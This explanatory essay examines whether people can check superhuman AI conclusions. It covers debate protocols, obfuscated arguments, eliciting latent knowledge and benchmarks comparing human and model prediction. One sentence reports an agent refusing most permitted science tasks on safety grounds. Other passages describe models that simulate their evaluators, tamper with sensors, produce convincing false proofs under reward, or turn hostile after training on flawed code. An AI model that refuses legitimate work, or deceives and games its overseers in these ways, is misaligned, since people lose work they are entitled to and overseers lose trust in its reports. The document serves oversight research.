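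A weak model's mistakes are often easy to see. As a model gets better at prediction, its remaining mistakes look more like the ones good mathematicians make and don't notice, so style becomes less useful as a sign of quality.

The reader could ask the model whether the proof is right, but the reply would also be predicted text, and might only be what a polite colleague would write. Some researchers hope to train models to report their hidden knowledge directly, which is a separate problem. In mathematics the reader can at least follow every step. If the model had instead written the results section of a drug trial, the reader would need a real trial to tell a correct forecast from a plausible table of invented patients.

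### Fine-tuning

Developers can also change a model's expectations by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Marks and colleagues describe a view on which these examples work like a very long prompt. Each example is evidence about who is writing, and the training gives more weight to authors who would have written it. In one experiment they cite, a model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names also gave 38 as the number of US states, as if it were writing in the 19th century.

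Another experiment supports the same explanation. Training a model to insert security flaws into code makes it express hostile aims in unrelated conversations. This hostility disappears if the requests in the training examples explicitly ask for flawed code, even though the code is the same. Someone who sabotages a program unasked is probably malicious, but may just be following instructions if the sabotage was requested.

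It isn't obvious which training examples would lead the model to write the Goldbach proof. Training on thousands of correct proofs by careful mathematicians would make it less likely to imitate a careless amateur. But a careful mathematician who had no proof would write that the conjecture is open. A model imitating that mathematician would accurately report what people know, which could differ from what the model can work out. Fine-tuning on good proofs would also improve the style of the model's bad proofs, making them harder to spot.

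### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reward the proof itself, which loosens the model's tie to human text. Developers often limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the most common penalty, there is an exact formula for the best policy the training could reach:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Hubinger and colleagues count this kind of training as another form of conditioning because it reweights the original predictions.

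Suppose that out of every 10,000 Goldbach pages the original model would write, one has a real proof, 100 have convincing false ones and the rest are obviously wrong. A reward of 1 with β = 0.1 multiplies the weight of a page by about 22,000. The result depends on who gives the reward:

| Kind of page | Original model | Rewarded by readers who pass anything convincing | Rewarded by a program that passes only real proofs |
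|---|---|---|---|
| Real proof | 0.01% | 1.0% | 68.8% |
| Convincing false proof | 1% | 98.6% | 0.3% |
| Obviously false proof | 98.99% | 0.4% | 30.9% |

Rewards from readers remove the obvious failures, but a convincing false proof is still 100 times as likely as a real one. Rewards from the program make real proofs common. Reinforcement learning therefore helps most where a reliable check already exists, and without one it can produce answers whose main strength is that they pass inspection.

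The penalty also affects whether people can understand the proof. Under the formula, the relative probability of any two real proofs doesn't change, so if a readable one was 1,000 times as likely as an unreadable one before training, it still is afterwards. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the reward alone determines which pages the model still produces, and a checking program accepts a real proof whether or not a person can read it. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because it can only reinforce a proof that the model happens to produce. If that happens once in 10,000 attempts, progress might be very slow.

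Networks that don't start from human text have no tie to it to lose. Marks and colleagues mention some that began with random settings and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without seeing a human game. Language models do start from human text, and Marks and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 with differing results on how much later training adds to it. One found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text. The other found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire the skill from scratch.

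### Do today's models still predict a character?

*When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, an article in The Argument, describes prompting a small base model with "who was the president in 1880". The model continued with invented prose in the style of a history textbook. Claude and ChatGPT don't do this, and the article argues that they are not simply next-token predictors. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent characters, describes a model after its later training as good at predicting what one particular character, the Assistant, might say.

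Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, defend a similar account with several kinds of evidence. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which makes sense if it draws on human characters to play the Assistant. The internal direction that separates the Assistant from other characters already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programming notebook, much as a base model might, and wrote no poem.

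A coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues is harder to explain as pure prediction. They wrote a message in which a user promises to give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads, and to ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result. Claude gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50% across many versions of the test. The missing word was part of the user's message, so predicting the Assistant's replies gave Claude no reason to prefer heads. Marks and colleagues conclude that it is somewhat too strong to view fine-tuning as nothing more than conditioning.

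In its own summary, Anthropic is confident that character simulation is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is the whole explanation or that it will persist through longer and more intensive training. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed it becoming a worse guide to assistants' behavior during 2025, when such training grew a great deal, but this was an impression and they don't report a measurement.

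Even a well-trained assistant may be able to play other characters. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a pattern of behaviour can be rare under the default instructions and common when a prompt asks for it. The paper is about personality and doesn't test mathematical ability, but a model might likewise be able to write as a mathematician and rarely do so unless prompted.

If today's models still predict what a character would say, their answer about Goldbach's conjecture may depend partly on how their training text describes AI assistants. That text includes older descriptions of chatbots that fail at arithmetic and newer ones of machines that prove theorems. A model trained on prediction alone would probably go on producing human-looking mathematics however good it became. To get a proof that no person could have found, someone would have to write a prompt that makes such a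 proof likely, or reward the model in training for producing one.

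## Checking answers one could not have found

Anyone can multiply 53 by 59 and confirm that they are factors of 3127, even without knowing how to find them. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. For the question "Does 3127 have a factor between 2 and 55?", the certificate is 53. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Doubling the length might multiply the time by four or eight, but not by ever larger amounts. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains questions outside P, but nobody has proved it. There may also be a fast way to factor that people have missed.

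The definition of NP guarantees a short certificate only when the answer is "yes". Suppose a couple has 100 wedding guests, ten tables, and a list of pairs who refuse to sit together. A seating plan that keeps those pairs apart is itself the certificate that one exists, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove, for every such list, that no plan exists.

### Four kinds of conclusion

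Whether people can check a superhuman conclusion depends on the evidence that comes with it. Some conclusions have a short certificate, such as the two factors or the seating plan.

Others have a certificate so long that only a machine can check it. Three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple, because 3² + 4² = 5². One puzzle is to find how far you can colour the whole numbers red or blue without giving all three numbers of any triple the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 can't. The colouring for 7,824 fills a few pages. The proof for 7,825 takes up 200 terabytes, about as much as 200 million long novels, so people need a program to check it. They also need one to check the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17 million lines.

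People can check some conclusions that have no certificate by observing the outcome. If a model predicts that a new alloy will survive a million bends, an engineer can bend a sample a million times and see whether it breaks.

Some conclusions have neither a certificate nor an outcome that would settle them. If a president accepts a peace offer on a model's advice, she will see what happens next but never what would have happened if she had refused. A war might follow even if the advice was good. A developer who asks a model whether a successor system is safe has a similar problem. Good behaviour in tests is only evidence about those tests, and the developer might learn that the answer was wrong only after the system has done harm.

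Even these questions usually have parts that people can check. The peace offer might depend partly on how many tanks the other side has, which a satellite photograph could show. Scalable oversight methods, which help weak judges supervise stronger systems, are designed to find the parts that matter.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two models argue in front of a human judge. Each model sees the question and states an answer, and the two take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

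"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the best reply to the other's last point instead of listing all the merits of both places. The judge therefore hears only one line of the argument, because the full set of branches would be much too large to show.

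Counting primes shows how the dispute narrows to one step. There are 25 primes up to 100, but Alice counts 91 as a prime and claims there are 26. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26. She gives 15 for the numbers up to 50 and 11 for the rest. Bob objects to the 11, so Alice splits that range and gives 6 for 51 to 75 and 5 for 76 to 100. Bob objects to the 5. After four more splits, they disagree only about 91. To settle the dispute, the judge has to do six easy additions and check that 91 is 7 × 13.

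Each split halves the range, so a dispute about all the numbers up to 2^300, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, would take only about 300 splits. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false figure to object to.

Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate with a formula. Let q be the question and let H be a judge who works in polynomial time. Alice can win if

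there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

Here x₁ is Alice's first statement, x₂ is Bob's reply, and so on. With no statements, the judge can answer only questions in P. With one statement from Alice, the formula describes NP, because her statement is a certificate. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formula describes PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer could decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. So with optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. Examples include who would win a perfectly played game of Go with a limit on the number of moves, and how a simulation would turn out after an exponential number of steps. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though this is also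 unproved.

The judge can reach the right answer without understanding much. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and they argue until their only disagreement is whether one statement follows from three others they both accept. The judge may not know what a "free functor" is, but can still see that the statement follows. The judge then has a reason to reject Alice's objection but couldn't explain why the theorem is true.

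### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob's job in the prime-counting debate is much harder than the judge's. To know which half of the range has the wrong figure, he has to count the primes himself. For numbers up to 2^300, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2^150 steps, too many for any real computer. Their theorem covers this case because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

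In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe testing debate with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to locate. They call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody had factored when they wrote.

A computer can show that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Similar tests work on RSA-2048, so both debaters know that it has smaller factors. The dishonest debater denies this by picking some number X and claiming that there are no factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which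 to challenge. If he guesses, his opponent splits the range he chose in the same way, and after enough splits they will almost certainly end up in a small range that contains no factors.

An honest argument and a dishonest one can look almost the same to the judge. Suppose the honest argument has a million steps, all correct, and the opponent insists there is a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks one step at random, the honest argument always passes, while a dishonest argument of the same length with a single flaw passes 999,999 times in a million.

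Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would make a real debate fail, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factors are hard to find and that failing to point to one proves very little. They were more worried by the physics questions in their tests, where they saw no easy way to find the flaw without checking every step. They describe how a dishonest debater can build such an argument from claims that sound reasonable and would support the wrong answer, but each have only about an even chance of being true. If he assumes twenty of these claims, about ten are probably false, and he doesn't know which ones either.

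Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can compute only in polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. This class is like NP, except that the checker can also use random numbers, and it is thought to be much smaller than PSPACE. Debate could still help with an argument too long for a person to read, but only if the argument is short enough, or robust enough to a few mistakes, for the debaters to check with their limited computing power.

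Some knowledge may not come with an argument that people can check. A doctor can be rightly confident in a diagnosis because she has seen thousands of patients, but be unable to write down steps that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by generalising from data. Debate is designed for the first kind, but a next-token predictor probably gets much of its knowledge by generalising.

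Even when an argument exists, it may be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation short enough for an AI to judge can become far too long for the AI to produce if a person must be able to judge every step. A 2024 protocol called doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring the whole human-checkable argument, so it can't help in these cases.

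### Replies to the problem

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and they continue with that subclaim. In the last round, Bob's estimate is compared with the human judgment. Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, with more points for larger errors.

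Suppose Alice's false claim depends on ten subclaims. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still be certain that the main claim is false. Any subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

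A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true, he can rate each at 90% and insist that the main claim is false, and each of his estimates is again off by only 10 points. To protect Alice, the theorem requires her argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is reasonably small.

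An argument's stability depends on how it uses its evidence. Suppose a claim about a drug rests on what most published studies find, and two thirds of them find that the drug works. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. A proof in which every one of a million steps must be right has a ρ of a million, which makes it about as unstable as an argument of that length can be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might use formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and save this kind of debate for messier evidence.

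The theorem also requires that Alice be able to answer every subclaim in at least one stable version of her argument. If she has only an unstable argument, she may lose even when she is right, but the guarantee against a dishonest Alice still holds. The number of subclaims in each round has to stay small, because the bound on Bob's work grows exponentially with it. The theorem's guarantee holds only on average over many questions. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but it builds him with a procedure that nobody could run, because each step needs the right answers. Developers would have to hope that training finds him. The original theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's authors later found and fixed the error.

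*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in them, Bob points this out and she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he works out from the structure of her argument, and they repeat the process with that subclaim.

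For example, Alice might claim that 66 of 99 papers support her. If most of the papers don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be lies, so Bob would catch one about a quarter of the time by checking a random paper from her 66. Ten independent picks would catch at least one about 95% of the time. But if she had claimed that 50 papers support her, a single lie could change the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol he doesn't have to, because Alice automatically loses if her argument is that easy to overturn.

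Checking a paper might itself need a debate, and so might checking the data behind it. If ρ is 4 and the argument is five levels deep, one debate has at least a 1 in 4^5 (1,024) chance of catching a dishonest Alice. About 3,000 debates would then have a 95% chance of catching her. The full argument, with 99 subclaims at each step, would have about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one gives a guarantee for each individual question, and honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob also doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. But Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. So within this framework, debate can't efficiently check delicate arguments, and obfuscation remains a problem for them.

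This is a problem for a claim that a successor system is safe. Such a claim may be more like a proof than a survey of papers, because a single dangerous behaviour makes it false. Developers could make the claim more stable by adding safeguards. If any one of three safeguards would prevent a disaster, an unsafe system must have three broken safeguards, and checking any one of them would reveal the problem. But a single flaw may break a safeguard, so the argument that it works could be delicate too.

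### Eliciting latent knowledge

People might ask a model what it knows instead of asking it for an argument. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it may be hard to train a model to answer honestly. The paper starts from a strong predictor, though one that predicts video rather than text.

A predictor helps run the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. It predicts what the camera will show next from the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might protect the diamond, but others might replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine either way, but the predictor would somehow have to take the tampering into account to predict it correctly.

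Christiano and colleagues consider adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on scenes that they fully understand and hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes that they don't. They describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the point that contains the diamond and says where it is.
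- A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

Both reporters give the same answers in scenes that people understand, so correct labels for those scenes don't favour either one. But if people mislabel 50 of 10,000 scenes because a trick fooled them, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and a perfect direct translator matches only 9,950, so training would favour the simulator. With a language model, the simulator might also be easier to learn, because the model has already been trained extensively to predict what people would say.

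In their Alignment Research Center report, the three researchers hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. The centre later held a prize competition for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, for example with changes in the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that a person would consider possible, then answer as if it were real. Its answers would vary a lot without revealing anything about the diamond.

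More recent work has made the difficulty precise but hasn't removed it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider training methods that evaluate a model only by its behaviour and do not favour one model over another that performs equally well. They prove that such a method may produce a model that simulates the evaluator even if the human feedback is perfect throughout training, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally will simulate the evaluator.

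One of their examples is a model trained to classify computer code as correct or incorrect. An engineer labels every training example correctly. The model could learn to predict whether code is correct, or whether the engineer would think it is. The two predictions differ only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem doesn't show how likely the bad result is. Real training methods do favour some models, perhaps simpler ones, over others that perform equally well, and this could favour either kind of reporter. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable model with enough information gives true answers exactly when it is honest. Correct feedback can therefore reward honesty during training, but it is difficult to make that honesty carry over to questions that nobody can grade.

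*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to help with this by conditioning a model on the quality of oversight. The model is trained on a range of standards, and in use it is conditioned on the standard of an ideal evaluator. This might work, but the model could instead learn to imitate a somewhat more careful human.

The theorem covers only methods that depend on a model's behaviour, so it would not apply to methods that examine the model's internals. The Alignment Research Center now researches such methods. *Returning to ARC*, a post by its executive director, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do and use them to detect misalignment.

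Even a perfect translator needs a human concept to translate into. The diamond is an easy case because people know what it means for a diamond to be missing. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If an advanced model uses very different concepts, it may be unclear what an honest answer to some of our questions would be.

### Real debaters and judges

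The debate theorems describe what good strategies can achieve, but developers have to find those strategies by training. Irving and colleagues worried that training could cycle between honesty and lying. Both models might learn to be honest and then lose the ability to expose lies, because they no longer encounter any. A model that went back to lying would then win for a while. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when honesty is the best strategy against every opponent, but their theorem doesn't prove this.

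Randomness causes trouble for the PSPACE result. Suppose Alice is simulating an epidemic in which each infected person has a 50% chance of infecting someone else. She could claim that the first thirty people infected nobody. Bob couldn't call any single step implausible, but the chance of all thirty is about one in a billion. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a different protocol for random steps, in which the prover gives a probability for each next step of a calculation and the opponent can stop the debate to dispute one of these probabilities.

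The theorems also assume that the judge's answer at the end of a debate is correct. If the judge is prejudiced, a perfect debate reaches the conclusion that the prejudice supports. Irving and colleagues point out that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debater might find it easier to exploit this habit than to correct it.

Even occasional careless mistakes by the judge could make a dishonest Alice hard to detect. In the five-level example above, the protocol might catch a dishonest Alice in only one debate out of 1,024. If the judge gets 1% of the final questions wrong at random, an honest Alice will lose about ten out of 1,024. To tell the two apart, we would need tens of thousands of debates and a very accurate estimate of how often the judge makes mistakes.

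Some arguments may also depend on ways of reasoning that people don't have yet. A debater who used statistics before a judge in 1600 would first have had to convince the judge that statistics works. Irving and colleagues think that an advanced model could face the same problem with us, and that the problem might be impossible to solve.

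## People and models compared at prediction

Researchers can compare how well people and models predict the same text. These tests go back to Shannon's guessing game of 1951, though he used a person as a stand-in for the ideal predictor. At about 4.5 characters per token, his estimate of the entropy of English equals a perplexity of roughly 7 to 60 per token. Language models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters fall inside that range, so his estimate doesn't settle whether people or models predict better.

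### Guessing the next token

Shlegeris and colleagues built a website to compare people and models directly. A player saw the start of a random web page, guessed the single token most likely to come next, saw the right answer, and moved on to the next token. The 60 players were staff or advisers of the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. Together they made 18,530 guesses.

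The players guessed the next token correctly 29% of the time. On the same text, GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, was right 56% of the time. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters, beat every player. Practice helped little. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their scores ranged from 26% to 32%.

The players may have lost some points because they think in words and the game uses tokens. Someone who correctly expects "unbelievable" still has to guess where the tokenizer splits it. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only the tokens that are whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell how much of this was due to word splitting, because counting only whole words also removes many rare names, and models estimate how often each rare name occurs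 far better than people do.

Memorization probably made little difference to the models' scores, though they might have seen some of the test pages in training. GPT-Neo-1.3B predicted 54.5% of tokens correctly in text from its training set and 54.7% in text held out from it.

### Estimating human perplexity

Developers train models on log loss, which scores probabilities rather than best guesses. To compare people with models on this measure, Shlegeris and colleagues needed people's probabilities. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities at every position in a text, so the researchers made a second game with easier questions. Each of its 54 players saw up to 120 tokens of a web page and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The player then chose the probability that a given candidate was the real one, from 11 options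 between 1% and 99%.

The researchers then worked out the probability that people give to the real token, y:

1. They turned each answer into a ratio. A player who gives the other candidate, x, a 20% chance against y's 80% treats x as a quarter as likely as y.
2. If h stands for people's probabilities, the ratio is r(x, y) = h(x)/h(y). All the probabilities add up to 1, so h(y) = 1 / (sum of r(x, y) over every token x, including y itself). Suppose there are only three tokens and the two wrong ones are each half as likely as y. The sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so h(y) is 1/2.
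3. Asking about every token would take 50,000 questions, but most of the sum comes from a few likely tokens. The researchers therefore let GPT-2 small pick the candidates, and divided each ratio by g(x), the probability with which GPT-2 small picks x. The average of these numbers estimates the sum. If GPT-2 small picks y 50% of the time and the other two 40% and 10%, the three numbers are 2, 1.25 and 5. In the long run they average 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 5 = 2, as before.
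4. They took the log loss of h(y) and averaged it over 120 real tokens. To reduce the noise, they estimated the difference between people's loss and GPT-2 small's, and then added GPT-2 small's known loss.

This technique is called importance sampling. Here it assumes that all the players share the same probabilities, which is only roughly true.

The players knew that one candidate came from a model, which could distort their answers. A player who thought GPT-2 small wrote exactly like a person should always answer 50%, however unlikely one of the tokens looked. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied the score for each round by the probability that GPT-2 small gave to the real token. A player then maximizes their expected score by answering h(x)/(h(x) + h(y)), whatever they believe about the model. Some players found the scoring hard to understand.

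People scored a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. With so few samples per text, the method tends to underestimate a predictor's loss, but in tests on models with known losses the error was at most about half a bit, much smaller than the gap between people and models. However, log loss penalizes overconfidence heavily, and most people have had no practice in giving exact probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues think this accounts for part of the gap. They conclude that human perplexity is high but don't claim to have measured it precisely.

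After peer review, one of the researchers said the original version of the paper had slightly overstated the results. He no longer thought GPT-2 small was clearly better than people, but he was confident that even the smallest base models in practical use are. The revised paper says that some people might beat models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with enough practice, but that even the best person would be very unlikely to beat much larger models.

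### Earlier claims and objections

Some earlier claims put people well ahead of models. In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro gave people a perplexity of about 12 and GPT-3 one of 20.5. His figure for people came from Shen and colleagues (2017), who had people rate how human various sentences looked, not predict text. They fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of the weak models of the time, and extended it far beyond their data. OpenAI once gave people a perplexity of 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a set of puzzles about single words, but cited no source. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the first figure and think the second was probably an educated guess. The closest earlier study, by Goldstein and colleagues (2022), had a similar result to theirs. The pooled guesses of 50 people on a podcast transcript were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

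One critic objected that the games test people on an unnatural task. Human brains may constantly predict words, and do it well, without our being aware of it. A player has to read a screen, think about the options and click, while the model receives the text directly and couldn't use the website. The critic thought that testing the brain's own predictions properly would require very detailed brain recordings. Someone replied that a calculator also receives its numbers directly, and people still rely on it because it is better at arithmetic. The reply seems stronger if the question is whether people can match or check a model's conclusions, because people can't check anything with a prediction they can't report.

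Another objection was that Go champions train for years and are the best of a very large number of players, whereas nobody has trained seriously at predicting tokens. One of the researchers guessed that the best people would still be worse than GPT-3, but wasn't sure about GPT-2.

A model can beat people on average loss with far less general ability than they have. GPT-2, for example, writes much less coherent text than people do. Writing well takes only one good continuation, while predicting well requires a suitable probability for every plausible one, including odd spellings, website menus and the names of obscure people.

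### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark called BrainBench to compare experts and models at predicting the results of studies. The researchers took 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each one that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". Experts saw both versions and chose the one they thought was real. For each model, the researchers calculated its perplexity on both versions, without asking it a question, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice.

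Guessing would give 50%. The 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, and those whose self-rated expertise on an item was in the top fifth averaged 66.2%. The models averaged 81.4%, and each beat the experts. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Base models did better than versions trained further for conversation, and Luo and colleagues suspect that this training hinders scientific inference.

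The researchers also looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts. If a model has memorised a passage, its perplexity is low even when an ordinary compression program can't shorten the passage much. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern and the abstracts didn't. This test is weak at detecting memorisation of a paper that appears only once in the training text, because it gave similar values for articles that certain models were known to have been trained on and articles they hadn't. As a better check, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers that didn't include the test items, and it also beat the experts.

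The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they must have been using the background and methods. That makes it less likely that they were just noticing clumsy edits. But scientists write their abstracts after they know the results, and may describe the background in a way that hints at what they found. The experts had the same hints, so the comparison is fair. Still, picking the real result from a finished abstract is probably easier than predicting it from a plan for an experiment.

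A model was right more often when the difference between its two perplexities was larger. Experts were also right more often when they felt confident. Someone using a model could therefore tell to some extent which of its predictions to trust. However, the difficulty of items for a model correlated only weakly with their difficulty for the experts (0.15), compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

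A follow-up study gives reason to doubt that the models reason about these abstracts as a neuroscientist would. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained models on two decades of neuroscience papers with the characters in reverse order, so that "decreases" became "sesaerced". The smallest model matched the experts on BrainBench and the largest beat them. The models trained on reversed text did at least as well as models trained on the same papers in the normal order.

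### Harder tests of scientific prediction

Other tests have given mixed results. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues compared GPT-4's forecasts of the effect sizes in a study of emotion and gender with those of 119 experts. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, and the experts' combined forecasts had a correlation of 0.87. But in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models without special training were no better than chance at picking which of two AI research ideas would work better, even when they could look up papers.

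*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some are multiple choice, but most ask for a number or a description of the result. Fifteen models, the newest from around the end of 2025, scored between 14% and 26%. Experts answering questions in their own subfields scored about 20%.

The experts were much better than the models at judging when they were right. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they rated very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever confidence they stated. This may differ from the BrainBench result because BrainBench takes confidence from the model's probabilities, while SciPredict asks the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Luo and colleagues had warned that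 asking a model in words may give less reliable judgements than reading its probabilities. So a model's probabilities might show how reliable it is when its own statements don't, though the two tests also used different models and questions.

The models also did better on questions that the experts rated as predictable, so people who can't predict better than a model may still be able to tell which of its predictions to trust.

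Newer systems can do research before they answer. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave AI agents up to eight hours, web access and a graphics processor to rank laboratory experiments by their outcome, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 0.478, but on only 44 of the 100 public tasks, because it refused most of the others on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.431 on all 100. In a typical run the agent put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. These scores don't show how well a chemist would do. The researchers chose many tasks partly for their difficulty, so the agents might do better on ordinary experiments.

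Sixteen more tasks used unpublished experiments, which no agent could have looked up or memorised. Twelve of the thirteen set-ups that Tu and colleagues tested did better than chance on them. The agents all scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when they ranked battery electrolytes by ion conductivity. When they ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages each can withstand, they scored between −0.55 and 0.07. A chemist who trusted the agents on voltage because of their record on conductivity would have been misled.

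Comparing several models' answers wouldn't have helped much either. The agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements, so the agents often made the same mistakes.

### Forecasting world events

Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported in February 2026 that people were still better than AI at predicting events in politics, technology and other fields. It projected that AI would outperform its community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

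By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had found no detectable difference between AI systems and superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on a regularly updated set of questions. This doesn't show that AI is better. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, argues that such wins are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

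Hindustan Times also reports that a developer of one AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it sounds, because luck can produce similar gains. If a million people each started with $35 and bet everything they had on sixteen even-money coin tosses in a row, about 15 of them would win every toss and end with about $2.3 million.

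The systems' advantage seems to come mostly from doing more of what human forecasters do. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that a language model can do a week of its author's research in half an hour. One system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question. A person with enough time could follow most of this work, so a system that beats people at forecasting isn't necessarily reasoning in ways they can't understand.

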